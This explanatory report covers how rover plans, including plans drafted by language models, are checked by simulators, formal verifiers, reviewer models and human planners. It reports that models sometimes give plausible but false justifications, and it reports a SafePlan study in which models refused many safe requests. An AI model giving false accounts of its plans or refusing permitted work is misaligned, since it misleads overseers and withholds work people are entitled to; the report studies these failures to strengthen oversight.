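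Wheel slip is particularly hard to predict, even from a previous crossing at the same place, which is about the best evidence planners can have. On sol 548, the rover tried to cross a sand ripple that it had crossed without trouble four months earlier. The planners had set a slip limit of 60%, and the rover stopped after 20 metres when it measured 65.5%. They raised the limit to 90% for the next attempt, but the rover stopped again because its average slip over 1.5 metres was 78%. On the third attempt, with settings for high-slip terrain, it crossed the ripple and drove 237 metres in total.

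A similar gap appeared on steep slopes in 2024. AutoNav was rejecting paths on the climb towards the crater rim, so the team considered raising its tilt limit for planning to 24 degrees. Engineers first ran thousands of Monte Carlo simulations on different terrains, and the results indicated that AutoNav would remain safe and successful. After the change, AutoNav no longer stopped for lack of a path, but between sols 1251 and 1264, four out of five drives ended early because the wheels slipped too much.

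The simulations apparently showed correctly how AutoNav would choose paths, but they did not prepare the team for how much the wheels would slip. Verma and colleagues attribute the slip to the steep slope, the loose sand and the rover's almost straight uphill heading. At the time, AutoNav predicted slip from tilt alone, so its prediction was the same for firm rock as for loose sand. A separate limit of 25 degrees on the rover's measured tilt stayed in place throughout, so the change did not depend entirely on the simulations.

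By contrast, predictions of energy and time tend to be too cautious. Parjan and Gaines cite a study of Curiosity in which activities ran 28% under their predictions on average. After the Onboard Planner took over on Perseverance, one drive went 70 metres farther than predicted and saved the team a sol. Waldram (2025) reports in *Mars 2020 Simple Planner Operations Rollout* that a plan may not take the battery below 40%, so the mission's cautious ground power model can also shorten a drive that the rover had enough energy to continue. This error is much safer than underestimating slip, but it reduces the mission's driving time.

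Light can also cause a simulation to differ from reality. A simulator that gives AutoNav a perfect terrain map skips the step in which the rover builds that map from camera images, and glare or deep shadow might cause errors in that step. The worst errors in the field test of ACE came from this step.

Engineers simulated very bright, dark and windy days for Perseverance's landing system. JPL's Swati Mohan told Mars Daily that they also flew the system on Earth to test the laboratory results in real conditions. *Assessment of the Mars 2020 Entry, Descent, and Landing Simulation* describes how engineers compared data from the descent with their simulation after the landing. A rover team can make this kind of comparison after every drive instead of once per mission, so it has many more chances to find and correct errors.

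### Correcting a simulator with past drives

A simulator could calculate slip from the physics of wheels and soil. Artemis, a model from MIT, Washington University and JPL, uses driving commands, the shape of the ground and the properties of the soil to predict a rover's motion (Tech Briefs, *Artemis*). But nobody has measured the soil along most of a new route, so even an accurate model may have to use guesses about its properties.

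The Perseverance team's newer method uses slip measurements from past drives, combining Curiosity's data with data from Perseverance's first 1,250 sols. Engineers grouped the measurements by tilt, in steps of two degrees, and calculated several slip values for each group, with different levels of confidence. For example, if half of the measurements at tilts of 20 to 22 degrees were below 15% slip and 95% were below 45%, a moderate table would list 15% for that tilt and a cautious one would list 45%.

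The rover stores several of these tables. When it enters a new region where the ground looks uniform, the team compares the slip measured there with the tables and selects the one that fits best. The choice also affects ACE, because higher expected slip means more uncertainty about where each wheel will end up. AutoNav then uses larger boxes around the wheels and rejects more paths, so a table that overestimates slip can stop the rover on safe ground. On slippery ground with few obstacles, a table with higher slip values lets the team raise AutoNav's slip limit from 60% to as much as 80%.

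A correction based on averages would be riskier. If activities take 28% less time than predicted on average, cutting every prediction by 28% would make the predictions right on average, but perhaps half the activities would take longer than predicted. Choosing a high value from the measured range keeps some margin, but as with slip predictions learned from pictures, the values may be wrong on new terrain.

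Engineers can also use old plans to test new software. NPM Direct can convert the rover's stored settings into the format a newer version of the flight software needs. Engineers can then run plans that Perseverance has already carried out and look for changes in behaviour. The Curiosity team asked for the same program so that it could test an update against thousands of past plans.

### Deciding when to trust a digital twin

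A digital twin can be accurate enough for one decision but not for another. SSim may correctly predict that a command will fail because the arm is in the wrong position, while its terrain map is too old to show a fresh pile of sand. A team validating a digital twin therefore has to test it separately for each kind of prediction the team relies on.

One direct test is to run the same plan on real hardware. In July 2022, the Perseverance team did this on the test rover with a plan that had passed in SSim. Waldram reviewed 25 problem reports connected with the newer planning system, and most concerned problems the team had caught on the ground, some of them with SSim. This is good evidence that checking on the ground catches real mistakes, though the reports cannot include faults nobody has noticed yet.

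The team also planned for faults in SSim itself. Hazelrig and colleagues list the conditions under which the mission would have gone back to its older way of commanding the rover, including a problem in SSim that left a gap in the validation of commands. If the team can no longer check a type of plan properly, it makes sense to stop sending that type until the simulator is fixed.

For some activities, the team doesn't rely on a prediction. To study the inside of a rock, Perseverance grinds away part of the surface and then holds two instruments 2.55 and 4.8 centimetres from the exposed patch. Grinding leaves piles of debris and occasionally breaks the rock, so engineers cannot predict the new surface accurately enough to place the instruments safely. They can estimate beforehand whether the instruments are likely to fit, which helps them choose a rock, but they always wait for pictures of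 the patch before sending the commands to move the instruments close to it.

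## What further checks does a plan written by a language model need?

Rule checks, geometric checks and simulation work the same way on any plan. But language models make some mistakes that human planners and scheduling programs rarely make, and researchers have built extra checks to catch them. They have tested most of these checks on drones, farm robots and simulated household robots, so the results only partly apply to a Mars rover.

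### Typical errors

Invented commands are the easiest errors to catch, because software can compare each command with a list of the real ones. In *AeroEval*, Astu, Rabha and Simmhan (2026) had a model write Python programs for drone missions. When they left out the code check, 4 of 10 runs of a search mission contained invalid commands.

Missing steps are harder to find, since nothing in the file looks wrong. In *VerifyLLM*, Grigorev, Kovalev and Panov (2025) compared household plans from five small models with reference plans. On average, each model's plans left out about ten of the reference steps. These models had at most 3 billion parameters, so they were far weaker than any model a space mission would use.

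A model can also misjudge where things are in an image. On a map with 50-centimetre pixels, a four-pixel error moves a waypoint by 2 metres, more than the 1.65 metres of spare room in the earlier corridor example. Giving the model exact dimensions as text does not always help. In *As You Wish*, Zuzuárregui and Carpin (2026) gave a model the size of a farmer's field, about 285 by 275 feet. When the farmer asked for a 300-foot row of seeds, the model planned one anyway.

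Language models sometimes give plausible but false reasons for their plans. *LLM-Enabled UAV Dispatch* (2026) lists invented constraints and coherent-sounding plans that cannot be carried out among the typical errors of models that assign drone missions. If a model writes that a waypoint lies on bedrock, a reviewer has to check the map, because the model generates the explanation in the same way as the waypoint.

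Finally, the same instructions can produce different plans, because models usually choose each piece of text partly at random. In the drone experiments, nearly identical instructions led to success in 5 of 10 search missions and 2 of 10 deliveries. A team therefore has to check the exact file it will send, and check again if anyone regenerates it, even if the same instructions produced a good plan before.

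### How often current models get a plan right

Until recently, most researchers concluded that language models could not plan. One common benchmark used puzzles with at most five blocks to stack, and early models often failed even those. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) wrote 360 much harder tasks, some with hundreds of blocks. They compared language models with two conventional planning programs, LAMA and Scorpion Maidu, and later added newer models. They checked every plan with VAL, the plan validator described earlier.

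| Program | All tasks solved (of 360) | Rover tasks solved (of 45) | All tasks solved with names disguised |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 14 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 16 | 231 |
| LAMA | 204 | 34 | 204 |
| Scorpion Maidu | 234 | 31 | 234 |

For the last column, random strings replaced all the meaningful names, such as "truck" or "drive". Gemini 3.1 Pro solved only 14 fewer tasks, so it was not relying mainly on familiar words. But it failed on 115 of the original tasks, and on the rover tasks it solved fewer than half as many as LAMA. The models also needed far more computing power than the planning programs.

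These tasks came with a complete formal description, but an operator's request does not. In *OrbitTAMP*, Takubo, Gammelli and colleagues (2026) tested how well models converted 300 commands for a spacecraft approaching another one into specifications. GPT-5.6 Terra produced exactly the right specification for 98% of the commands. Qwen3.5-9B, which is small enough to run on limited hardware, did so for 70% to 78%, depending on the set of commands. A parser with hand-written rules and no language model scored 92% on familiar phrasing but only 57% on terse radio-style commands.

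At a success rate of 98%, a team that sent one request per sol would get about one misreading every 50 sols. Takubo and colleagues generated their requests from templates, so real requests may be harder.

### A strict output format

The simplest extra safeguard is to make the model write the plan in a fixed format. Takubo and colleagues used a structured file with fields for the spacecraft's movements, their durations, the waypoints, the limits and the operator's priorities. The model may leave a field blank for planning software to fill in later. If an operator asks the spacecraft to approach slowly and then circle the target for two orbits, the model records the two orbits and leaves the length of the approach blank. A format that required a number there would make the model more likely to invent one.

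Without the format, the same GPT-5.6 Terra rarely produced the mission the operator wanted. This comparison exaggerates the format's benefit, because without it the model reached its limit of 3,000 tokens (pieces of text) on roughly half the commands, and each of these counted as a failure.

A format check guarantees that other software can read the file and that each field contains a permitted kind of value, but the value may still be wrong. With the hand-written parser, 85% of the radio-style commands led to a completed trajectory, but only 60% produced the requested mission. In the other 25%, the trajectory met the safety limits but was for the wrong mission. *Foundation Models for Autonomous Space Robotics* (2026) makes the same point about optimisers, which solve the problem in the file even when the operator meant something else.

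In the drone experiments, 151 of 293 draft programs passed checks on their syntax, commands and apparent purpose, but 103 of those 151 then failed in simulation or in the review of the simulated flight. When the researchers relied on the code checks alone, delivery drones flew into a building in 8 of 10 runs.

### Returning errors for repair

*LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (Kambhampati et al., 2024) proposes that a language model draft the plan and that outside checkers, called critics, test it. If a critic finds an error, the model gets the error message and writes a new draft. This continues until a draft passes every check or the attempts run out.

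The guarantee depends only on the checkers. If they never accept a plan that breaks a coded rule, the loop never outputs one, however bad the model is. But the loop may end without producing a plan, and it doesn't check rules that nobody has coded.

Repeated attempts are risky when the checker itself makes mistakes. Let *q* be the share of drafts that are good and *f* the share of bad drafts that the checker wrongly accepts. If it accepts all the good ones, the share of accepted plans that are bad is

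(1 − *q*)*f* ÷ (*q* + (1 − *q*)*f*)

Suppose a model gets 20 of every 100 plans right, and the checker accepts all the good plans but also a quarter of the bad ones. It then accepts 20 good plans and 20 of the 80 bad ones, so half of the accepted plans are bad.

Takubo and colleagues had Qwen3.5-9B repair its specifications when a checker found formatting errors or movements that contradicted the command. They tested this on the same commands they had used to develop the model's instructions. Allowing up to two repairs raised the share of correct specifications from 75% to 88%, but allowing up to five brought no further gain. Most of the remaining errors were valid in form but wrong in meaning, so the checker did not detect them.

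AeroEval adds a simulated flight to the cycle of checking and revising. Software and a language model first check the program. If it passes, a simulated drone runs it, and the language model compares the flight with the request. After any failure, the revised program starts again at the first check, because a repair can introduce a new error. The table shows simulated runs that used o3-mini both to write and to review the programs.

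| Mission | Successes with one draft | Successes with checks and up to 15 drafts |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery | 2 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Farm survey | 1 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Cable inspection | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Radio tower inspection | 0 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Search and track | 5 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

With Gemini 3.1 Pro, total successes rose from 21 of 50 to 47 of 50. Both kinds of check contributed. In a separate comparison with at most three repairs, o3-mini succeeded in 44% of runs with only the program checks, 56% with only the flight review and 88% with both.

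These figures may be too favourable, because a run counts as a success when its program passes AeroEval's own checks. When experts judged 15 simulated flights, they rejected 12, but the reviewing model accepted 3 of those 12. The sample is small, so the true rate of such mistakes could be between about 9% and 53%. Astu and colleagues conclude that the reviewer cannot be the only safeguard. They also flew three accepted programs on a small real drone, after an expert had reviewed each one. Each program flew once in an open field, and all three flights succeeded.

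The repairs cost only about 3 cents per draft with o3-mini, but some were slow. Successful radio tower runs took up to 2.4 hours including simulation, which would take a large part of Perseverance's six-hour planning day.

### Blocking forbidden continuations

Instead of waiting for a complete draft, software can prevent the model from writing certain errors at all. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text. Constrained decoding sets the probability of every forbidden piece to zero and rescales the rest:

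*p*′(*w*) = *p*(*w*) ÷ (sum of *p* over all permitted pieces)

Suppose a rover's motors are cold, and the model gives "drive" a probability of 60%, "preheat" 30% and "wait" 10%. The software removes "drive" and divides the other two probabilities by their sum, 0.4, which raises "preheat" to 75% and "wait" to 25%.

The finished plan cannot contain a forbidden step, as long as the software tracks the rover's state correctly. But a series of permitted steps can still lead to a dead end. Suppose the rover has 450 Wh left and must keep at least 400. A photograph uses 40 Wh, which leaves 410, so the software allows it. The radio pass that has to follow uses 20 Wh, which would leave 390, below the limit. The software has to either look ahead before allowing the photograph or go back and remove it.

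Rules that require something to happen eventually cause a similar problem. An unfinished plan can't break the rule "send the data before the end of the day", because the model could still add that step. The software can enforce such a rule only by refusing to let the plan end without the required step.

Related methods control a robot's next movements rather than a day's plan. *Specification-Aware Distribution Shaping for Robotics Foundation Models* (2026) changes a model's probabilities as little as possible while ensuring that its actions meet a temporal-logic rule to a chosen level. *Composing Learned Robot Behaviors with Temporal Logic at Runtime* (2026) has a model propose several short sequences of actions, then runs the one predicted to make the most progress toward satisfying the rule. This is a weaker safeguard, because even the best proposal may break the rule. Kapoor, Vemprala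 and Kapoor (2024), in *Logically Constrained Robotics Transformers for Enhanced Perception-Action Planning*, report that a method of this general type satisfied its rules 74.3% more than the alternatives they tested, though this improvement does not guarantee compliance.

Stronger guarantees need stronger assumptions. *Towards Safe Robot Foundation Models Using Inductive Biases* (2025) adds a safety layer that works with any model, but only if the software has the robot's state and an exact formula for each constraint. *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (2026) considers it infeasible to verify a whole model with current tools, so it leaves safety decisions to a separate part that uses simple measurements, such as the distance to an obstacle. Loose sand fits neither approach well, because nobody has an exact formula for it and no distance sensor can detect it.

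### VerifyLLM

A second language model can look for problems that no written rule covers. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes formal guarantees from statistical and empirical evidence. A second model's approval is empirical evidence, so its value depends on how well that model has judged plans whose quality was already known.

VerifyLLM reviews household plans in two stages. First, a language model translates the task into temporal logic. A program called Spot checks the formula's syntax, and the model gets up to three attempts to correct it. Next, a model reviews the plan one step at a time, using the neighbouring steps and the conditions named in the formula. It keeps, moves or removes each step, or adds a missing one before it. VerifyLLM repeats this until the plan stops changing.

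In one example, a plan for making tea repeats the pouring step and leaves out the tea bag. VerifyLLM removes the second pouring step and adds a tea bag.

Grigorev and colleagues tested it on 71 instructions from VirtualHome, a simulated home. The original plans came from Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model. The alternative reviewers examined pairs of neighbouring steps, reasoned about each transition, or did the same with more context. The table shows the average number of errors per plan.

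| Reviewer | Model used | Missing steps | Extra steps | Order errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 10.28 | 9.14 | 16.48 |
| Neighbouring pairs | Llama | 10.38 | 11.40 | 19.04 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | Llama | 10.38 | 9.35 | 16.80 |
| Reasoning with context | Llama | 10.38 | 13.47 | 22.84 |
| VerifyLLM | Llama | 11.18 | 9.13 | 15.12 |
| VerifyLLM | Claude | 10.17 | 8.32 | 9.47 |
| VerifyLLM without temporal logic | Claude | 10.25 | 8.25 | 9.80 |

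Much of the gain in VerifyLLM's best result probably comes from using Claude. With Llama, VerifyLLM reduced order errors only slightly and left more steps missing. Grigorev and colleagues did not test the alternative reviewers with Claude. Removing temporal logic also made little difference, raising order errors only from 9.47 to 9.80.

Even with Claude, the number of missing steps barely fell. That would be a serious weakness in planning for a vehicle, because one missing step can ruin a plan. The scores are also hard to interpret because each plan is scored against a single reference, so a good plan that does things differently scores badly. Order errors are counted position by position, so one extra step at the start can make every later step count as an error.

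In VerifyLLM, a language model makes every decision about the plan's steps, and Spot checks only whether the formula is well formed. Despite its name, VerifyLLM therefore does not formally verify the plan.

### SafePlan

*SafePlan* (Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to screen a request before it writes a plan. The model identifies the action, the people and objects involved, and the location. It then checks whether the law, the organisation's rules or the needs of a particular person rule out the task. For example, it should reject a request to hand a cup of hot water to a two-year-old.

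The researchers tested this on 127 safe and 494 unsafe requests. For comparison, they gave the same models ordinary instructions.

| Model | Safe requests accepted, ordinary instructions | Safe requests accepted, SafePlan | Unsafe requests accepted, ordinary instructions | Unsafe requests accepted, SafePlan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 100% | 71% | 61% | 7% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 61% | 74% | 6% |
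| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 100% | 57% | 86% | 8% |

SafePlan blocked most of the unsafe requests, but it also refused 29% to 43% of the safe ones. A mission could not work with a check that rejected a third of its good plans, unless people could overrule it quickly. These results come from older models, and newer ones might be better at telling safe requests from unsafe ones.

The paper reports no statistically significant difference in correct decisions for Gemini 1.5 Pro, but this appears to be an error. The model decided correctly only with SafePlan on 268 requests, and only with ordinary instructions on 37. By a standard statistical test, a difference that large is very unlikely to be due to chance.

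In the second part of SafePlan, a model lists the conditions that must hold before, during and after each action. A model then writes the robot's code. SafePlan checks the code against the list up to three times and blocks it if every check finds faults. Obi and colleagues tried this on 18 simulated household tasks, chosen because earlier systems often failed on them. The reported success rate rose from 22% for GPT-4o alone to between 84% and 95% with SafePlan.

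"Success" here includes blocking faulty code. On tasks that tested whether the code used only objects in the scene, GPT-4o with SafePlan scored 100% without running any programs. Blocking is better than a crash, but the robot did none of the tasks. The results on ambiguous wording are stronger evidence of useful work, because the models ran the code for at least five of the six tasks and none of it crashed.

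### Separate models for the plan and the rule

Zuzuárregui and Carpin combine language models with a real model checker. Their system works as follows:

1. One model writes a farm robot's mission, and a separate model writes a temporal-logic rule from the same request. To keep their interpretations independent, the system compares only the number of tasks each one found.
2. Spot generates sample runs that satisfy the rule.
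3. A third model, from a different company, decides whether the samples match the request. A person can also do this.
4. The model checker SPIN tests whether every path through the mission satisfies the rule.

The first two models were versions of Claude, and the third was GPT-5. The system succeeded in 63 of 70 attempts across 14 missions. It did better with precise requests (24 of 25) than with vague ones (19 of 25), and it succeeded in all 20 attempts at missions from real farmers.

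One request was for "2 CO2 readings of two trees next to each other", which could mean one reading at each tree or two. The third model rejected the first interpretation, and the system corrected it. SPIN can detect a conflict between a mission and a rule, but not which of them is wrong. The system treats the rule as correct because the third model has approved it, and requests a new mission.

SPIN formally guarantees that the mission satisfies the rule, but the rule covers only what the second model included. The 300-foot row of seeds appears to come from a mission that the study counts as successful in all five attempts. The plan did what the farmer asked, and no rule required the robot to stay inside the field. Zuzuárregui and Carpin suggest adding constraints that apply to every mission. A field boundary would be a good candidate, as would a rover's flight rules.

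### Can a model find its own mistakes?

Kambhampati and colleagues argue that language models cannot reliably check their own plans. *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique* (2025) agrees that earlier attempts at self-checking were discouraging, mainly because the models judged their own work poorly. It proposes a more structured method, in which the model works through the plan and checks whether the current state meets each action's preconditions. This resembles what VAL does, except that the model may get a step wrong.

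GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote valid plans of more than 200 steps without any tools, which would be very difficult if they could not keep track of the state. These newer results weaken the older argument that a model asked to check each precondition will miss most errors.

But a model is less likely to detect its own misreading of the request or the map. AeroEval's reviewer gave the same verdict all three times on 14 of 15 flights and still accepted 3 bad ones, so repeating the review would not have exposed most of its mistakes. Takubo and colleagues also had Qwen3.5-9B write several interpretations of a command and choose one. Writing five interpretations instead of three made it more likely that the correct one was among them, but the model did not choose it more often.

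A second model that reviews the plan helps most if it makes different mistakes from the model that wrote it. If each misreads 1 request in 20, independently, both misread the same request only once in 400. If the same ambiguous phrases mislead both, the rate stays close to 1 in 20. Using models from different companies may help, but they can still misread the same phrase.

A check that adds new information is more reliable than a second review of the same information. When Claude revised its waypoints for Perseverance, it used the same images as before. A simulator can add information by reporting a collision, and a command list can do so by showing that a command name does not exist. AeroEval could use more checks of this kind. Its reviewer reads a description of the obstacles and a list of flight positions, and has to work out whether the flight would hit an obstacle. A geometric check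 could calculate this directly.

### When the rule is wrong

A language model can also make a mistake in translating a rule, and then even a perfect checker tests the wrong thing. Take the rule "whenever the rover is on ripples, the slope must be under 10 degrees". In temporal logic it should be:

always (on ripples → slope < 10°)

The arrow means "if … then", so the condition is true whenever the rover is not on ripples. If the model writes "eventually" instead of "always", the condition has to be true only once, so a plan that starts on bedrock passes even if the rover later crosses a steep ripple.

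VerifyLLM's example formula for "heat water, add tea, serve" has a related weakness. It requires each step to happen eventually but does not specify an order, so serving first would also satisfy it. A correct formula would nest the steps: eventually heat the water, after that eventually add the tea, and after that eventually serve.

The farm system uses a form of temporal logic for describing tasks that finish, so it has no "always" operator. "Until" can often replace it. For instance, the rule could require the robot to stay inside the field until the mission is complete.

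As with a planning model, engineers can test a translated rule on short plans whose correct results they already know. Three are enough to expose the likeliest mistakes in the ripple rule:

- **Plan A** crosses bedrock at 4°, ripples at 14°, ripples at 8° and bedrock at 12°. It should fail.
- **Plan B** crosses only bedrock, at 4° and 12°. It should pass.
- **Plan C** crosses bedrock at 4°, ripples at 8° and bedrock at 5°. It should pass.

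| Translation | Plan A | Plan B | Plan C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always (on ripples → slope < 10°) | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Eventually (on ripples → slope < 10°) | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Eventually (on ripples and slope < 10°) | Passes | Fails | Passes |
| Always (on ripples and slope < 10°) | Fails | Fails | Fails |

Only the first translation gives all three expected results. Plan A is essential because the second translation would pass any test that used only good plans. Plan B matters because the third translation requires the rover to visit a ripple.

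A reviewer who does not know temporal logic can also test a rule by looking at the farm system's sample runs. However, random samples can miss a mistake. If one in ten runs that satisfy the rule crosses a steep ripple, five samples would include no such run 59% of the time. The samples also show only runs that the rule allows, so if the rule is too strict, every sample may look fine, and the mistake appears only when the checker rejects a good plan. Showing the reviewer some rejected runs as well would help.

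A more systematic method is to have two people or models translate the rule separately. Software can then search for a run that satisfies one version but not the other. For the first two translations in the table, it might find a run that starts on bedrock and then crosses a ripple at 14 degrees. An engineer only has to say whether the rover may do that. The software will find no difference if both translators made the same mistake, so the team still needs test plans with known results.

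## What do human planners check, and how often do people miss a machine's errors?

Even with automatic checks, people have to notice problems that the software has no rule or data for, and decide whether the plan is good enough to send. On a rover mission, these people have usually spent the same shift writing the plan. Experiments in other fields suggest that people often miss a machine's errors, especially when the machine is usually right.

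### The review on a rover mission

The twin rovers Spirit and Opportunity landed in January 2004. Barrett, Bass and colleagues (2009), in *A Retrospective Snapshot of the Planning Processes in MER Operations*, describe how their team worked after five years on Mars. Each shift had six engineering positions and ten hours to produce commands for up to three sols. The team inspected the plan together at four points:

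1. A team-wide meeting chose the day's activities.
2. After a first round of drafting, the team inspected the schedule, the reports from the automatic checks and a 3D view of the planned movements.
3. When the command sequences were finished, the team met again to inspect and approve them.
4. Software then merged and tested the sequences, and the team inspected the result before approving it for uplink.

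Barrett and colleagues call this work "intensely manual" because people read through each newly written sequence in detail. They note that this much manual work gives people chances both to make mistakes and to recover from them.

While the Ingenuity helicopter was flying, Perseverance's robotics team had up to six people on a weekday shift: three rover planners, two people who handled rock samples and one who worked on the helicopter. Two more rover planners could join on Fridays, when a weekend plan might combine complicated arm work with a drive. Verma and colleagues recommend seating the planning roles in one room, partly because the arm commands call the sampling commands and both groups judge whether a target is safe to approach.

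The planners' main screen for driving, MobSketch, shows the terrain in 3D from the rover's navigation cameras and from orbit. It overlays the planned path, the path from the latest simulation and the zones the rover must stay inside or out of. Planners can change the drive until the team locks the plan for delivery, whereas on earlier rovers they had to stop sooner to leave time for adjusting commands by hand. Late edits can improve the drive, but they leave less time for anyone else to check the changes.

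Many people take part in planning, but few of them look closely at the drive. The Planetary Society's *Practicing Mars 2020 rover operations, on Earth* describes a rehearsal in which about 20 people on shift, with many more scientists following, had a little over three hours to agree on a plan. A reviewer with an hour to check a plan of 1,000 commands would have 3.6 seconds for each. Reviewers can do this only because most commands come from tested templates, which lets them concentrate on the values someone entered that day.

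### What people add

New pictures can show a change that does not appear in any stored number. On sol 548, Perseverance slipped on a sand ripple it had crossed before. A picture from its rear camera showed that the old tracks were smooth with clear wheel marks, while the new ones were uneven and churned up. After a second attempt, both front wheels were at or near the crest, so the planners, drawing on experience with earlier rovers, decided to continue forward instead of backing away. In December 2025, ground-level pictures also led planners to change an AI-planned route between sand ripples.

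People also judge which risks they know enough about to accept. In early 2022, the Perseverance team had to get the rover to an ancient river delta, either by driving 2.4 kilometres straight across sand or nearly 5 kilometres around it. The team had no record of how AutoNav performed in dense sand. They expected driving without it to be four times slower, so the short route would have taken about as long as 9.6 kilometres of the easier ground. They took the longer route, whereas a program that minimised distance would have selected the shorter one.

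Scientific purpose is harder to put into a rule. The Spirit and Opportunity team archived every observation sequence that had run on Mars, and often reused one instead of writing a new one. Several sequences could produce the same kind of observation, however, and Barrett and colleagues report that people still had to choose the best one based on the angle to the target, the time of day, the lighting and how much the data mattered. Scientists also had to decide when to stop for a discovery and when to continue towards a distant goal. According to Mars Daily, the note-taker on the Perseverance team records the reasons for such decisions so that the next day's team knows why the plan changed.

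Planners also need judgement when a vehicle is ageing or damaged. Perseverance's ArmSketch program puts arm activities in an efficient order and writes the commands. For each target, it offers up to two arm positions that would not cause a collision, and the planner approves one. By sol 562 it had written 233 of the mission's 300 arm sequences. But planners did not use it when they first tested the arm on Mars, and they generally avoid it when they investigate or recover from a fault. Because the software handles the routine work, people are left to plan the activities in which the rover is least likely to behave normally.

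### From MAPGEN to Copilot

People have been reviewing rover plans made partly by software since 2004. *Mixed-Initiative Planning in MAPGEN*, by Bresina, Jónsson and colleagues, describes the program that helped produce daily activity plans for Spirit and Opportunity. "Mixed-initiative" means that people and software build the plan together. MAPGEN broke each science activity into its parts, worked out when the computer had to be on and added heating. A simulation then predicted the battery charge. If the predicted charge fell too low, the human planner deleted or shortened activities and moved others to fill the gaps, while MAPGEN kept the timing constraints satisfied.

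The constraints made small changes easy and large ones hard. Moving an activity from one sol to another violated constraints already in the plan, so people rarely asked for it. A tool like this can affect a review without hiding anything, because a reviewer who would prefer a different plan may accept the draft if changing it would take an hour.

At first, planning one sol's activities took up to four hours. The team later added a simple spreadsheet to estimate the energy and time for a sol in less than 15 minutes. Starting from that rough plan, the team could often plan activities for up to three sols in less than 45 minutes. It then used MAPGEN mostly to inspect a plan that already fitted.

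MAPGEN did not model everything the rovers needed, so staff added notes to the finished schedule by hand, and scripts turned the notes into extra commands. As the rovers aged, the team used this step to add new housekeeping commands without rebuilding the planner. Bresina (2007), in *Mixed-Initiative Planning in Space Mission Operations*, reports that MAPGEN was still in use after more than two years on Mars and that lessons from it influenced the design of a planning system for Curiosity.

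By March 2021, Perseverance's ground scheduler, Copilot, was scheduling the rover's heating and when it was awake or asleep every day (Yelamanchili, Rabideau and colleagues, 2021, *Ground and Onboard Automated Scheduling for the Mars 2020 Rover Mission*). People still fixed the start times of the main activities and checked Copilot's schedule. Deliz and colleagues point out that people can't make this final check once the rover does its own scheduling, so the plan has to be well defined and the planning program has to be intuitive and trustworthy.

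### What Crosscheck explains

MAPGEN let people drag an activity as far as its limits allowed, but it did not show why a plan could not work. Copilot has a companion program, Crosscheck, to explain such problems. *Using Explainable Scheduling for the Mars 2020 Rover Mission* (Agrawal, Yelamanchili and Chien, 2020) describes how Crosscheck finds the reason when Copilot leaves out an activity.

Copilot places activities in order of priority and, like the Onboard Planner, never moves one afterwards. Crosscheck first looks for the point in that order at which the missing activity stopped fitting. Changing anything placed after that point cannot help. Crosscheck runs the scheduler with only the first half of the list and tries to add the missing activity. If it fits, the obstacle is in the second half. Otherwise, the obstacle is in the first half. Crosscheck keeps halving the part that contains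 the obstacle, so a list of 64 activities takes about six runs.

Next, Crosscheck works out the times at which each of the activity's constraints can be met. Suppose a photograph has to start between 12:00 and 13:00, has to follow a drive that ends at 13:30, and needs a camera that is free all day. Each constraint can be met on its own, but the first two conflict. Crosscheck tests single constraints, then pairs, then groups of three, and reports the smallest group that conflicts. In realistic plans, it had never needed a group larger than three. If all the activity's constraints can be met together, Crosscheck looks for a problem with energy, peak power, heating or the rover's sleep.

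The planner sees five timelines: the activities already placed, those still waiting, those left out, the energy used and the peak power. Clicking a point on the energy timeline lists what has used the most energy up to then. In one example, warming the rover for driving had used about 232 watt-hours and warming the arm about 162, far more than anything else on the list, so a planner who needed more energy could save little by removing small activities.

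The list can also mislead because it includes every activity since the start of the plan. If the battery has fully recharged partway through, activities from before the recharge still appear, even though they did not contribute to a later shortage. Agrawal and colleagues planned to correct this.

Crosscheck shows which constraints conflict, but in 2020 it did not yet recommend a specific change. Yelamanchili, Agrawal and colleagues (2020) write in *Ground-Based Automated Scheduling for the Mars 2020 Rover* that the planner can change the activity missing from the schedule, the one it conflicts with, or something placed earlier that affects where the conflicting one goes. In one of their examples, an activity could not run during a radio pass. Planners cannot move an orbiter, so the practical fix was to change the activity's permitted times. A planner has to know which constraints come from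 physics or another team's schedule and which are only preferences.

Evidence on Crosscheck's use is limited. Its developers held weekly sessions with science planners before landing and reported positive feedback. In most cases, the planners could tell from Crosscheck's short notes what to change. Some found terms such as "valid interval" unfamiliar, and the developers expected new users to need in-depth training. The developers published neither counts of correct diagnoses nor a comparison with planners working without Crosscheck.

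Crosscheck also explains only why an activity is missing from the schedule, and cannot show that a scheduled activity should not be there. Agrawal and colleagues consider unwanted activities the easier problem because a person who sees an activity in an invalid place can usually work out which constraint was left out, but this depends on the person noticing that the placement is invalid.

### Experiments on automation bias

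Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) tested it with 80 students in a simulated flight task. Some had a computer aid that monitored the gauges and recommended actions. The aid was highly reliable but not perfect, while the gauges were always correct.

The information students needed was on the screen each time. When the aid failed to report an event, students who had the aid responded 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without one facing the same events. When the aid recommended something that the gauges contradicted, students followed it in about 65% of cases.

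The students had to react within moments while doing other tasks, whereas rover planners have hours and can rerun a simulation. The students were also beginners. But in *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998) found similar errors among professional airline pilots. The pilots missed about half of the events that their automation failed to report, and nearly all of them shut down an engine after a false fire warning that other instruments contradicted. Adding a colleague may not help much. In *Aircrews and Automation Bias* (2001), Mosier and colleagues found that two-person crews made about as many of these errors as pilots working alone. A rover team has more people and more time, but it could still miss errors at an approval meeting if everybody assumes somebody else has checked the details.

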